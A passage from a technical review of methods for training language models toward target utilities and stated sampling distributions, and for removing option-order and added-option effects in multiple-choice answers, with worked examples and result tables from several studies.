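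The score fell partly because it depends on logits, and a larger κ turns the same utility shift into a larger logit shift. If the shift had stayed at 0.10 utility units, quadrupling κ would have lowered the score from 0.948 to about 0.80. The actual score was 0.496, so the model also became less consistent when measured in utility units. Continuity got worse too, and rescaling the logits can't explain that because the continuity test depends only on which option leads.

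A low κ also has a drawback. At κ = 1, the near-neutral copy should choose portfolio A in the worked pair one time in eight, although A is almost two utility units worse. Someone who delegates investments may want far fewer such choices. Lowering the temperature is probably a better way to get them than raising κ in training. Choice probabilities depend on κ divided by the temperature, so the κ = 1 copy at temperature 0.25 should choose between two portfolios about as decisively as the κ = 4 copy at temperature 1. Both would choose A about 1 time in 2,400. At these temperatures, however, a third option would affect the κ = 1 copy less, shifting its log odds by about 0.4, compared with 1.1 for the κ = 4 copy.

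### Training on the best answer

Other projects have trained models towards specified preferences without giving them target log odds. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) taught GPT-4o to play a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, in which one player cooperates or defects and the other sees this before choosing. They trained one version of the model on the best strategies for a self-interested player and another on the best strategies for a "moral" player, who gives equal weight to its own expected payoff and to the payoff it would get if the opponent used the same strategy.

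In one training example, both players get 81 points if they both cooperate and 38 if they both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 90, and the cooperator gets 34. The model is equally likely to move first or second. It is to assume that 33% of opponents cooperate when moving first, 28% return cooperation, and 11% cooperate after a defection, the rates observed in an experiment with people. The self-interested player's calculation is:

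- moving second, defect, because 90 beats 81 and 38 beats 34
- moving first, cooperate, because 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2, while defecting earns 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7

The moral player should return cooperation instead. If both players defected in response to cooperation, they would average 62 points over the two roles, compared with 81 if both cooperated in return. With half the weight on this comparison, the loss of 19 points outweighs the gain from defecting.

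Lu and colleagues wrote 400 examples for each player, each spelling out the reasoning and ending with the best strategy. Training then made these answers as probable as possible. For the first move above, cooperating is better by 3.4 points, but the example answer would be the same if the margin were 34. Ideally, such training gives the best strategy a probability of 1 every time, which corresponds to an infinite κ. Example answers could in principle also teach utility matching if they appeared in the right proportions. For the worked portfolio pair with the risk-averse target, 574 of every 1,000 one-letter answers would need to be A.

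To test the result, Lu and colleagues sampled strategies at temperature 1 and fitted a softmax choice model to them, so their choice probabilities are estimates from the fit. The moral version's estimated weight on universal behaviour was 0.41, with a standard error of 0.04, against a target of 0.5. It also had a strong estimated aversion to earning more than the opponent, at 0.44 against a target of zero. For the self-interested version, both targets were zero. Its aversion fell from 0.61 to 0.22, but its weight on universal behaviour rose from 0.05 to 0.17. Lu and colleagues suggest that their data may not identify this weight well, or that the training set was too small.

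Some individual choices cast more doubt on whether the self-interested version learned the utility function. It cooperated as first mover in every Prisoner's Dilemma, including one with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10 points. Under the beliefs used in training, the expected payoff in that game was 19.8 points for cooperating and 23.3 for defecting. Lu and colleagues attribute this cooperation to their training examples, many of which they had selected because cooperating first was the best move.

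Two games that were not in the training data tested how far the preferences transferred. In the trust game, one player invests money and the other can return part of the proceeds or keep everything. The self-interested version returned money 55% of the time, even though keeping everything always earned it more. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get almost nothing if the other refuses. The self-interested version accepted every offer of 40 points but no offer of 15, though refusing left it with only 10. GPT-4o had accepted 54% of the offers of 15 before training, so training towards self-interest made it less self-interested in this game.

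Lu and colleagues also tested the models on subjects outside the games. The training changed behaviour there, but not always in the direction that the utility function implies. In dilemmas about driverless cars, both versions approved of cars that save the most lives, but the self-interested one was less willing to buy such a car when family members would be inside, which fits its training. When the models set prices for two competing firms, the moral version charged less than the self-interested one, and under prompts that stressed competition it charged well below the price that theory predicts for self-interested rivals. This does not fit the moral utility function, at least if the payoffs are the firm's own profits. If both firms always charged the same price, each would earn most at the monopoly price, so a moral player should charge more than a self-interested one.

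### Training on statements and on a simulated public

In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) trained models to adopt a described person's attitude to risk. A model labelled the people in 400 short biographies as risk-seeking, risk-neutral or risk-averse. DPO then raised the probability of statements that fit the label relative to statements that did not. For example, the statement that risky bets feel thrilling fit a risk-seeking person. None of the statements involved evaluating a particular gamble, so the training targeted a general attitude to risk rather than a numerical utility function.

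The test did use gambles, with new biographies. Each model compared a gamble, such as a 30% chance of $200 and a 70% chance of $100, with seven sure amounts, and accepted or rejected each one. The point where it switched from accepting to rejecting shows roughly what the gamble was worth to it. Liu and colleagues turned off random sampling, so they measured single choices, not probabilities. The prompt also told the models to switch exactly once, so the test could not reveal inconsistent answers.

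They summarised the answers with a weight on losses relative to gains and an exponent for gains, where higher values mean more appetite for risk and values above 1 favour gambling. Before training, Llama 3 8B gave losses more weight for people described as risk-seeking throughout (0.42) than for those described as risk-averse throughout (0.32), the reverse of what the descriptions imply. After training, the weights were 0.16 and 0.55. Attitudes to gains barely changed, and the exponent was 1.213 for the risk-seeking group and 1.212 for the risk-averse group. A second model, OLMo 2 7B, moved in the same directions by smaller amounts. The training therefore carried over from general statements to choices about losses, but the people described as risk-averse still gave losses less weight than gains. Scores on the MMLU exam questions, a test of general ability, stayed the same.

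For utility control, *Utility Engineering* aims to change a model's utilities to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly. The researchers collect preferences from simulated citizens, whose profiles are based on United States census data. The paper reports that this reduced political bias and carried over to scenarios outside the training data. Most of the paper's outcomes are sentences about the state of the world, so a model can't handle new ones by learning a formula with two numbers, as it could with portfolios.

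Even a perfect match to the assembly's utilities would not amount to utility matching with a single κ. *Utility Engineering* fits its utilities to counts of sampled answers with a Thurstone model that, unlike Case V, gives each outcome its own amount of noise. The probability of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (utility of x − utility of y) / √(noise variance of x + noise variance of y) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a utility difference of 1, the probability is 84% if the two variances add up to 1, and 69% if they add up to 4. The same difference in utility can therefore go with quite different odds, depending on which outcomes are on offer.

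## Training models to sample from stated probabilities

A utility function determines a model's choice probabilities indirectly, through the scale κ. A prompt can also specify them directly, for example by asking for a random number from a named distribution. Baldelli and colleagues trained twelve models on such prompts, then tested them on distributions, wordings and tasks that were not in the training data. This test was harder than the one used for the portfolio-trained models.

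Without such training, models sample badly. In a test from *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), models generated heights that should have had a standard deviation of 10 cm, but it was only about 1 to 6 cm for every model. *Do LLMs Play Dice?* (2024) found that models understood distributions they could not sample from, so a lack of understanding doesn't seem to be the cause. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest models can turn a random seed in the prompt into a draw from the right distribution, but can't sample reliably without a seed.

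### Soft and hard targets for a 70–30 choice

Suppose that a prompt asks for "tea" with a probability of 70% and "coffee" with 30%, that each word is one token, and that the model currently gives them 95% and 5%. Training with soft targets compares the two distributions directly. The loss is the KL divergence of the model's probabilities from the target:

0.7 × log(0.7 / 0.95) + 0.3 × log(0.3 / 0.05) = 0.32

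It reaches zero only when the model's probabilities are 70% and 30%. A training step changes each logit in proportion to the target probability minus the model's, so it lowers the logit of "tea" in proportion to 0.25 and raises that of "coffee" by the same amount.

Training with hard targets never shows the model the percentages as a target. A program draws one word from the 70–30 distribution, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word:

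| Word drawn | How often | Loss | Push on the logit of "tea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 70% | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| coffee | 30% | 3.00 | −0.95 |
| Average | | 0.93 | −0.25 |

The average push is the same as with soft targets, even though most draws push the wrong way. Hard targets therefore need more examples. Baldelli and colleagues used 32 draws for each prompt and about ten times as many training steps as with soft targets. That many draws would show a 70–30 split only to within about 8 percentage points. When they trained four of the models on soft targets for a similar number of steps, the two methods produced equally accurate samples, as the algebra suggests they should.

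Both methods aim for log odds of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85.

### Answers that take several tokens

Most numbers take more than one token, so a soft target has to cover a tree of possible answers. Suppose that the answers are 10, 12 and 7, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and that each digit is a token. Adding up the answers that pass through each branch gives the targets:

- first token: 1 with 70%, 7 with 30%
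- after 1: 0 with 43%, 2 with 57%
- after a complete number: the marker that ends the answer, with 100%

The program draws one answer and averages the KL loss over every step on the way to it.

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Here the most likely first token has a probability of 70%, although no answer has a probability above 40%. Small errors also accumulate, so a model that puts 99% of its probability on valid tokens at each of eight steps produces a valid answer only 92% of the time.

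Changing the temperature distorts the answers further, because it acts on each token separately. At a temperature of 0.5, every token's probability is squared and the results rescaled to sum to one:

| Answer | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5, token by token | Same squaring applied to whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 30% | 26% |
| 12 | 40% | 54% | 47% |
| 7 | 30% | 16% | 26% |

At temperature 1, 10 and 7 are equally likely. At temperature 0.5, the model gives 10 about twice as often as 7, only because 10 shares its first digit with 12. *Do LLMs Play Dice?* suggests that layered probabilities like these may be one reason models sample poorly.

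A model's answer probabilities on a single prompt differ most from its answer frequencies across prompts when it works from a random seed. If the prompt supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the model answers "tea" whenever the number is below 0.7, it gives nearly all its probability to one answer on each prompt but still says "tea" 70% of the time over many seeds. A researcher would therefore find an extreme preference from the log odds on one prompt but a moderate one from counting answers over many prompts.

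These complications don't affect a one-letter choice made without reasoning, because the letter is the whole answer. They would matter if utility matching had to hold for choices that a model writes out in words.

### Distributions left out of training

The twelve models were Qwen3 in five sizes, Gemma 3 in four, Llama 3.2 in two, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B. Baldelli and colleagues trained on 24 families of distributions, including the normal and the binomial, and held back 12 more for testing, including the Bernoulli family, to which the 70–30 choice belongs. Some held-out families closely resemble a training family, but a mixture with four separate peaks does not.

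They also tested the 24 training families with parameters outside the range used in training. For example, the mean of the normal distribution ranged from −2 to 2 in training and was 3.5 in the test.

To measure the error, they drew 1,000 answers per prompt, sorted the valid ones, and took the average distance between each number and the value it should have had. They divided the result by the width of the middle 90% of the target distribution. A perfect sampler would score about 0.01 on a normal distribution, because even correct draws vary by chance. The table shows the median error across families for six of the models:

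| Model | New families, before | Soft | Hard | New parameters, before | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.356 | 0.177 | 0.166 | 0.362 | 0.287 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.246 | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.053 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.247 | 0.135 | 0.156 | 0.269 | 0.149 | 0.086 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.104 | 0.120 | 0.265 | 0.083 | 0.057 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.168 | 0.196 | 0.186 | 1.166 | 0.233 | 0.114 |
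| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.635 | 0.149 | 0.112 | 0.773 | 0.064 | 0.048 |

A few enormous numbers inflate Llama's scores before training. Elsewhere, the error typically fell by a factor of two to four. This is good evidence that the models learned something more general than the training distributions, though even the best scores are several times what a perfect sampler would get. The KL divergence fell roughly tenfold, but partly because the models learned to write numbers with five decimal places, as in the targets.

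The improvement also held when the wording changed, though the changes were mild. Baldelli and colleagues put the parameters into a structured data format, added an irrelevant sentence about the weather, or turned the request into a question. All twelve models had a lower KL divergence with the worst wording after training than with the best wording before training.

Baldelli and colleagues tried seven temperatures on the untrained models. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 lowered Qwen3-14B's error only from 0.246 to 0.209, and fewer than 30% of its answers were valid at temperature 3. A higher temperature would have been enough if the models had ranked the numbers correctly and only been too decisive. Temperature rescales the log odds, as κ does, but it can't change which tokens a model ranks highest.

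The choice of training distributions also matters. Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models on lists of equally likely answers, such as fruits or dates. When Baldelli and colleagues applied this method to four models, the KL divergence on the new families was 2.7 to 5.7 times as high as with their own soft targets, even though the earlier method used about seven times as many training steps. They suggest that a model trained only on equal probabilities never learns to produce unequal ones. Utility matching depends on unequal probabilities, so the same problem could affect a model trained mostly on ties.

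### Cities, weekdays and exam questions

The training used only prompts for numbers, but it also changed answers in ordinary language. Before training, Qwen3-14B answered "Wednesday" to 80% of requests for a random weekday. After training with either method, its most common answer made up about 40% of responses, still far above the 14% expected from an even spread over seven days. Baldelli and colleagues also sampled 100 answers to each of 102 such requests. In Qwen3-14B, the share of distinct answers rose from 11% to 49% with soft targets and to 36% with hard targets.

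A request for a random city has no stated distribution to compare the answers with, so greater variety does not show greater accuracy. The variety also depended on the length of training. In the longer soft-target run on Qwen3-14B, the median number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability for a request fell from 211 to 54. Accuracy on the numerical distributions was about the same, so better sampling alone cannot explain the extra variety after the shorter run.

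A wider choice of first tokens also doesn't guarantee more varied answers. In Llama 3.2 3B, the average number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability rose from 29 to 86 with soft targets, while the share of distinct answers fell from 36% to 19%. Some of the added variety also came from wrong answers. The share of Qwen3-14B's answers that appeared on Zhang and colleagues' lists fell from 80% to 65%. Part of that fall is harmless because some lists were incomplete, but Baldelli and colleagues consider it a real drawback for the complete lists.

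Another test did state a target. Each model wrote 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions, one per request, under an instruction to spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D. The first three columns of figures in this table give the share of correct answers that would have to move to another letter to make the spread even. The last three give the share of questions that followed the required format:

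| Model | To move, before | Soft | Hard | Usable, before | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 19.2% | 11.6% | 15.6% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.4% | 18.4% | 19.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28.4% | 31.5% | 23.8% | 100% | 64.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.6% | 18.7% | 18.9% | 95.0% | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16.6% | 6.1% | 7.2% | 100% | 21.2% | 35.1% |

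Balance improved in most of the twelve models, but the improvement was statistically significant in only four with soft targets and two with hard targets. GPT-OSS appears best only when its unusable questions, which were the large majority, are excluded.

This task is hard partly because a model writes all four options before it names the correct letter, and by then the options largely determine that letter. To balance the letters, the model has to vary where it puts the correct option as it writes the list, and training on single numbers gives it no practice at that. The test also can't show whether this training reduces order effects, because it measures where a model places correct answers, not which position it favours when choosing.

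### What the training cost

The clearest loss was in arithmetic reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average score over the twelve models fell from 0.645 to 0.529 with soft targets and 0.551 with hard ones, even when any answer containing the right final number counted as correct. The change varied widely between models. GPT-OSS fell from 62% correct to 2% with soft targets and 3% with hard ones, while Qwen3-14B rose from 86% to 90% with soft targets and 88% with hard ones.

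Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have made the models reason less. If so, training on one-letter choices could do similar damage, because they are even shorter. Average scores on the MMLU exam questions rose slightly, so checking only MMLU, as Liu and colleagues did after training models on attitudes to risk, would have missed this loss.

On the general ability tests combined, eight of the twelve models scored best before training. But the ability to predict ordinary text stayed the same or improved in eleven of the twelve with soft targets and ten with hard targets, which suggests that the training did not simply flatten every probability.

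### Post-training and the spread of answers

After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This post-training can make the model's answers less varied, because reward training with a weak KL penalty turns even small differences in reward into large differences in probability.

The evidence on how much post-training narrows models' answers is less direct. Baldelli and colleagues attribute the narrowness partly to post-training, which rewards successful or preferred answers rather than variety. But every model they started from had already been post-trained, so they can't separate its effect from that of the first stage of training. Within each model family, the largest model gave less varied answers than the smallest. For Qwen3, the share of distinct answers was 57% at 0.6 billion weights and 11% at 14 billion.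 Size and post-training may both contribute to that difference.

Their own experiment is also a form of post-training, and it mostly widened the spread. The effect therefore depends on what the training rewards.

### Keeping confidence accurate during preference training

*CATTO* (Parikh, Sai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the different problem of keeping a model's confidence matched to its accuracy while DPO trains it on which answers people prefer. DPO constrains the relative probabilities of two answers but not how confident the model is in either.

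They add a second loss to DPO. Let c be the probability of the model's favourite token and z the chance that this token is correct. The added loss on each token is

z × (1 − c) + (1 − z) × c

The true z is unknown, so the method estimates it from the gap between the model's probabilities for the correct token and the most probable wrong token. For rejected answers, the method reverses the target.

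They tested the method on Qwen3-4B, using classification and multiple-choice tasks. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. In percentage points, the errors were:

| Task | Before DPO | After DPO | DPO with CATTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Bench 2 | 21.7 | 19.4 | 15.1 |
| SNLI | 25.2 | 26.7 | 19.1 |
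| ANLI | 24.7 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| TLDR | 28.1 | 28.5 | 26.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.8 | 25.9 | 23.3 |

CATTO reduced the error on every task, and its accuracy was either higher than plain DPO's or within about 1.5 points of it. DPO itself did not clearly raise the error on these tasks, since its effects roughly cancel out on average. The harm was clearer when Parikh and colleagues trained on MMLU and tested on the same five tasks, where DPO raised the error on four of them by 0.8 to 5.9 points.

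If the favourite token is correct 70% of the time and z is fixed at 0.7, the added loss is 0.42 at the accurate confidence of 0.7 but 0.30 at a confidence of 1, so on its own it would push the model towards certainty. Parikh and colleagues justify the loss by proving that its expected value with the true z is an upper bound on the calibration error, but in this example the bound is lower for the overconfident model. The estimated z and the reversed target for rejected answers may explain why confidence improved anyway. The added loss would be a poor way to teach a 70–30 choice, whereas the KL loss for that choice has its minimum at exactly 70%.

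### Stated odds and preferences

A model that follows the 70–30 instruction exactly has log odds of 0.85 in favour of "tea", and so does a model that values tea 0.85 units above coffee and matches its utilities at κ = 1. Changing the instruction to 30–70 would distinguish them, because the first model's log odds would become −0.85 although nothing about the drinks had changed. Its odds reflect how well it follows the numbers in the prompt, so they are not evidence of how much it values tea.

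A better test of preference is to have the model choose without giving it the numbers. The portfolio-trained models come closer to passing this test, because their target utility was in the training and not in the prompt. Distribution training might weaken preferences measured this way. A model that has learned to spread its answers over more cities might also spread its choices more evenly between a good portfolio and a bad one, which would lower κ. Baldelli and colleagues did not test choices between options of known utility, so we don't know whether this happens.

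## Methods that remove the effects of order and added options

Buchanan and Foster reduced order and added-option effects while training a model towards a utility function. Most other researchers who work on these effects want a model to give the same answer to an exam question, or to pick the same tool for a job, however the options are listed, and they don't have a utility function in mind. Their methods range from asking the question several times to changing how the model reads a list.

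Nearly all tests of these methods use questions with right answers. Researchers count how often answers change and how often they are right, but rarely measure the log odds. A guarantee that follows from a method's design also holds for questions about preferences. How often answers change may differ for these questions, because order decides more answers when the options are close, and two portfolios are often closer than a right answer and a wrong one.

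Instructing the model to avoid bias doesn't help much. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, added an instruction to GPT-3.5 Turbo's prompt to consider the shuffled options without bias. They measured bias by how much accuracy varied with the letter of the right answer. The standard deviation was 5.5 points without the instruction and 6.1 with it. Reasoning before answering reduces order effects on exam questions, as Li and colleagues found, but in the portfolio experiment it also changed the models' attitudes to risk.

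### Averaging over orders

The most direct way to remove order effects is to ask the question in every possible order, average each option's log probability across orders, and turn the averages back into probabilities. Shuffling the original list then has no effect at all on the result, because the same prompts go into the average. The number of prompts grows quickly, from 2 for two options to 24 for four and 40,320 for eight.

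Zheng and colleagues describe a version that takes less computation because it uses only rotations. For four options these are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, which put each option at each letter once. Two options have only two orders, and both are rotations, so for a pair the method is exact and gives the position-corrected gap. With more options, rotating the original list leaves the average unchanged, but shuffling it can change the average. Rotations mostly keep each option next to the same neighbours, so if an option gains from following a particular rival, that gain does not cancel out.

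In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026) measured how much option order still affects answers after averaging over rotations. They gave 1,200 four-option questions to two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. When they asked each question once with the options in their original order and once in reverse, the answers differed 42% of the time for the smaller model and 28% for the larger. Averaging over the four rotations of each order reduced these figures to 19% and 15%. It also raised accuracy from 49% to 55% for the smaller model and from 67% to 71% for the larger.

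Three ways of combining the model's answers across option orders gave about the same accuracy: averaging probabilities, averaging log probabilities and taking a majority vote. Averaging log probabilities, which utility matching requires, left the fewest order effects in all eight settings where the model still did better than guessing.

People who run small models on their own computers often save memory by storing each weight in fewer bits. Khan and colleagues tested whether, for a given amount of weight data read, it is better to use more bits per weight or to run the model on more option orders. Two orders with 6-bit weights read 22% less data than one order with 16-bit weights and were 3 to 4 points more accurate. Four orders with 4-bit weights read slightly more data than the single 16-bit pass and were no more accurate, though their answers changed less often with order. For these two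 models, the best combination was therefore 6-bit weights and up to four orders. The study simulated the rounding with the simplest method, so the best balance between bits and orders could differ for other methods or larger models.

Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, reduced the computation needed to average over option orders by processing the question once and reusing the result for every order. If the question takes 60 tokens and the options take 40, then 24 orders take 2,400 tokens without reuse and 60 + 24 × 40 = 1,020 with it. In their tests, the saving was between 36% and 55%. The model still has to process the options once per order, so the saving is largest when the question is long and the options are short.

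Making answers more consistent doesn't always make them more accurate. Averaging raised the accuracy of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, from 63% to 93% on one set of science questions but lowered it from 55% to 45% on another. Khan and colleagues cite two related studies. Hanna and Feng (2026) found that rotating the options often improves accuracy, but that two other methods that need no answer key don't reliably improve it. Ok and colleagues (2026) found that averaging over an order and its reverse makes answers more stable, partly because the model keeps choosing the same wrong option.

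Averaging over too few orders can also fail to help. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports that averaging over two random orders of a list of labels gave worse results than using one. Two random orders may not balance the positions, so the same option can benefit from a favoured position in both.

Averaging over option orders works even on models that return only text. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, calls it the only workable remedy for such models. For a choice between two options, it only doubles the number of questions.

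Correcting for position does not remove the effect of an added option. Buchanan and Foster's independence scores are already corrected for position, and they still imply shifts of up to 2.7 logit units.

### Dividing out a prior over labels

A cheaper approach is to measure a model's lean towards each letter on a few questions and then correct all the others. Zheng and colleagues introduced such a method in 2023 under the name PriDe. It assumes that

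probability of a label ∝ prior for that label × belief in the option listed there

For two options, taking logarithms turns this into the sum of an order part and a content part. PriDe estimates the order part once instead of separately for every question.

The mirrored pair of portfolios from the beginning can serve as the estimation question. Its order part of 1.0 corresponds to a prior of 73% for A and 27% for B. Suppose that the model then answers a new question, asked in one order only, with 60% for A and 40% for B. The correction has three steps:

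- divide A's probability by its prior: 0.60 / 0.73 = 0.82
- divide B's probability by its prior: 0.40 / 0.27 = 1.48
- rescale so that the two sum to one: 36% for A and 64% for B

The correction reverses the answer. If 5% of the questions are used for estimation, it needs an average of 1.05 prompts per question for two options and 1.15 for four, compared with 2 and 4 for rotation averaging.

The method's weakness is that it assumes one prior fits every question. Qwen 3 8B had a bias of 0.3 logit units towards A on one selection of portfolio pairs, but about 1.0 towards B on others. Correcting the others with a prior estimated on the first selection would increase their bias towards B from about 1.0 to about 1.3.

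Guda and colleagues compared several methods on three small models and four sets of questions, and their results fit this explanation. PriDe raised accuracy in the original order and evened out accuracy across the letters more than any other method. But it nearly tripled the variance of each option's probability across different orders of the same question, as one would expect if the prior were right on average but wrong for many individual questions.

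A prior is also specific to one version of a model. In Khan and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-0.6B answered D 40% of the time at 16-bit precision, but answered A 78% of the time at 4-bit precision.

*SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) estimates a model's position preferences from prompts with no meaningful content, then places the right answer more often in positions the model is less likely to choose. The second step can't be used on preferences, which have no right answer. The estimate from the first step could be used to correct them, but the results on identical portfolios suggest that it would overcorrect. In Qwen 3 14B, the order part was 7.7 on identical portfolios and averaged 1.4 on real choices, so subtracting 7.7 would leave an average lean of 6.3 in the other direction.

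Removing the letters can reduce the effect of order, but Zheng and colleagues advised against it because it made most models less accurate. When they had GPT-3.5 Turbo write out its chosen option instead of a letter, the standard deviation of its accuracy across positions fell from 5.5 to 1.0 points. When they kept the letters but scrambled them, it fell only to 5.1. They concluded that most of the bias comes from the letters rather than the positions.

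Experiments on newer models suggest instead that an option's position matters more than its letter. Teng and colleagues varied the letters and positions separately in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B. Swapping only the letters changed 14% and 9% of answers, respectively, while moving the options with their letters changed 23% and 12%. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models via Shared Positions* (2026), a study of models that also process images, likewise found order effects when the prompt had no letters. A mirrored pair swaps both letters and positions, so the correction works whichever causes the effect.

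### Training on shuffled orders

Training can reduce the order effect in the model itself, so that each question later needs only one prompt. The simplest method shows the model questions with their options in random order and rewards the right answer. Teng and colleagues did this using LoRA and 9,100 questions. Before training, shuffling the options once changed 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 12% of Gemma's. This fell to about 7% for both models after one pass through the data, and about 6% after three. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) cites similar work by Teke, in which a model trained on shuffled options still changed 2.3% to 2.8% of its answers.

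Guda and colleagues trained on the inconsistency directly, without using right answers. Their loss has two parts:

loss = variance of each option's log probability across orders + λ × entropy of the answers

The first part is zero when every option keeps the same probability in every order. A model could achieve that by giving all options equal probability every time, so the second part penalises spreading the probability evenly.

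That second part conflicts with utility matching. Suppose one model gives the bold portfolio its target probability of 62% in both orders, and another gives it 99% in both orders. Neither has any variance, but the first has an entropy of 0.66 and the second 0.06, so the second has the lower loss. This is reasonable for exam questions, where a confident answer may be right, but it turns a mild preference into a near-certain choice. Buchanan and Foster's mirrored-pair term avoids the problem because a separate term fixes the size of the log odds.

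On average, the method reduced the variance in probabilities across orders by 58% and roughly halved the share of answers that changed when the options were reversed. The variance also fell by 32% to 86% on sets of questions that the model had not trained on. The detailed results are uneven. For Phi-2, training and testing on the same questions reduced the variance by only 16% to 20%, while training on one set and testing on the others reduced it by 64%. One would expect the opposite, and the paper does not explain the difference.

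None of this training is guaranteed to remove the order effect. In the copies of Llama 3.1 8B trained on portfolios, the effect almost vanished on one narrow kind of question, where the target log odds are known. On a broad mixture of questions with random orders, a noticeable part of the effect has remained.

### Sorting the options

A program can sort the options alphabetically before adding them to the prompt, which takes almost no computation. Every ordering of the same options then produces the same prompt, so shuffling them beforehand has no effect.

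The model still favours some positions, and alphabetical order now determines which option benefits. When Teng and colleagues sorted the options from Z to A instead of A to Z, 7.2% of Gemma's answers and 8.5% of Qwen's changed, with no loss of accuracy. The two orders are equally arbitrary, so a stable answer under one of them doesn't show that the model prefers that option.

For measuring utilities, sorting the options alphabetically could be worse than ordering them randomly. If each portfolio's description starts with its expected return, "12%" comes before "5%" because alphabetical sorting compares the first characters. On a grid from 2% to 18%, every portfolio with a return of 10% or more would come before every portfolio with a lower one. If the model tends to choose option A, this would increase its apparent preference for high returns. In the example with an order part of 1.0, the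 bold portfolio would always be option A, and its choice probability would be 82% instead of 62%. With random orders, the effect of position would at least vary independently of the returns, so a fit could estimate it.

Added options also remain a problem, because a new option pushes everything after it in the alphabet one place down.

### Shared positions for all options

Language models of this kind are transformers, which process a prompt through attention. Each token draws information from other tokens, normally only earlier ones, and how much it draws depends partly on the tokens' position numbers. Set architectures remove two effects of reordering a list of options. Reordering gives the same words different position numbers, and it changes which options can draw information from which others.

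McIlroy-Young and colleagues proposed Set-Based Prompting in 2024. It starts every option at the same position number and uses an attention mask to stop the options from attending to one another. Tokens after the list can attend to all the options but get no information about their order, so the model gives the same answer for every order, in a single pass and without further training. Set-LLM, which Egressy and Stühmer proposed in 2025, also lets tokens within the prompt attend to later ones, and fine-tunes the model to adapt it to this change.

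Both methods guarantee order invariance, but added options can still change the answer. The token that produces the answer collects information from every option in the set. When portfolio C is added, that token also uses information from C, which changes how it uses information from A and B.

Set-Based Prompting, which involves no training, also reduces accuracy considerably. In Teng and colleagues' tests, its accuracy was about 50%, compared with almost 80% for ordinary prompts after training. Set-LLM reached 72% to 76%, but they had to write their own version because the original code was not public, so these results may understate the method's accuracy.

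Reading a separate score from each option isn't enough either. *Maya a1* (2026) examines a decision model that does this and points out that such a model can still learn to favour a position if right answers appear there more often during training. The score must not depend on the other options or on the option's place in the list.

### Prism-1: scoring each option alone

Prism-1, which Teng and colleagues released in October 2026, meets that condition by its design. It takes the form that their proposition requires, a softmax over scores that each depend on one option. The prompt starts with a shared context that contains the question and asks whether the following candidate is the correct answer. Each option then forms a block of its own. If the context is 100 tokens long, the layout is:

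| Part of the prompt | Position numbers | What its tokens can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Shared context | 0 to 99 | Earlier tokens of the context |
| Option 1 | 100 upwards | The context and earlier tokens of option 1 |
| Option 2 | 100 upwards | The context and earlier tokens of option 2 |
| Option 3 | 100 upwards | The context and earlier tokens of option 3 |

No tokens follow the blocks, so no token's computation uses more than one option. The model processes each block just as it would if that block were the only option after the context. It processes all the blocks in one pass and the context only once.

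At the last token of each block, the program reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and calculates

score = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A softmax converts the scores into choice probabilities. Suppose the model puts equal probability on "yes" and "no" for the bold portfolio, which gives a score of 0. For the cautious one it puts 38% on "yes" and 62% on "no", a score of about −0.5. The softmax gives the bold portfolio 62% and the cautious one 38%. If portfolio C is then added, with 2% on "yes" and 98% on "no", its score is −3.9, and the three probabilities become 61%, 37% and 1%. The odds of bold to cautious remain 1.6 to 1 because their scores have not changed.

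The formula also makes sense for questions with right answers. If each "yes" probability is the chance that an option is correct, judged independently of the others, then the softmax gives each option's chance of being correct given that exactly one is.

Teng and colleagues tested which parts of the design matter. When they let the options draw on one another and changed nothing else, accuracy fell by 5.2 points in Gemma and 2.9 in Qwen. Adding an irrelevant option then moved 3.5% of Gemma's answers and 1.3% of Qwen's from one original option to another. They also tried a weaker connection between the options, with a strength the model could learn. After training, the connection was at about 4% of full strength. Accuracy didn't improve, and added options still changed around 1% of answers.

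The guarantee holds only if the software applies the mask correctly. In the software version that Teng and colleagues used, one standard attention routine let later tokens influence earlier ones in Gemma 4, so appending a single token changed earlier logits by up to 17.6. They switched to another routine for that model. Adding an option can also change the outcome of a near tie through numerical rounding.

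### The methods on the same questions

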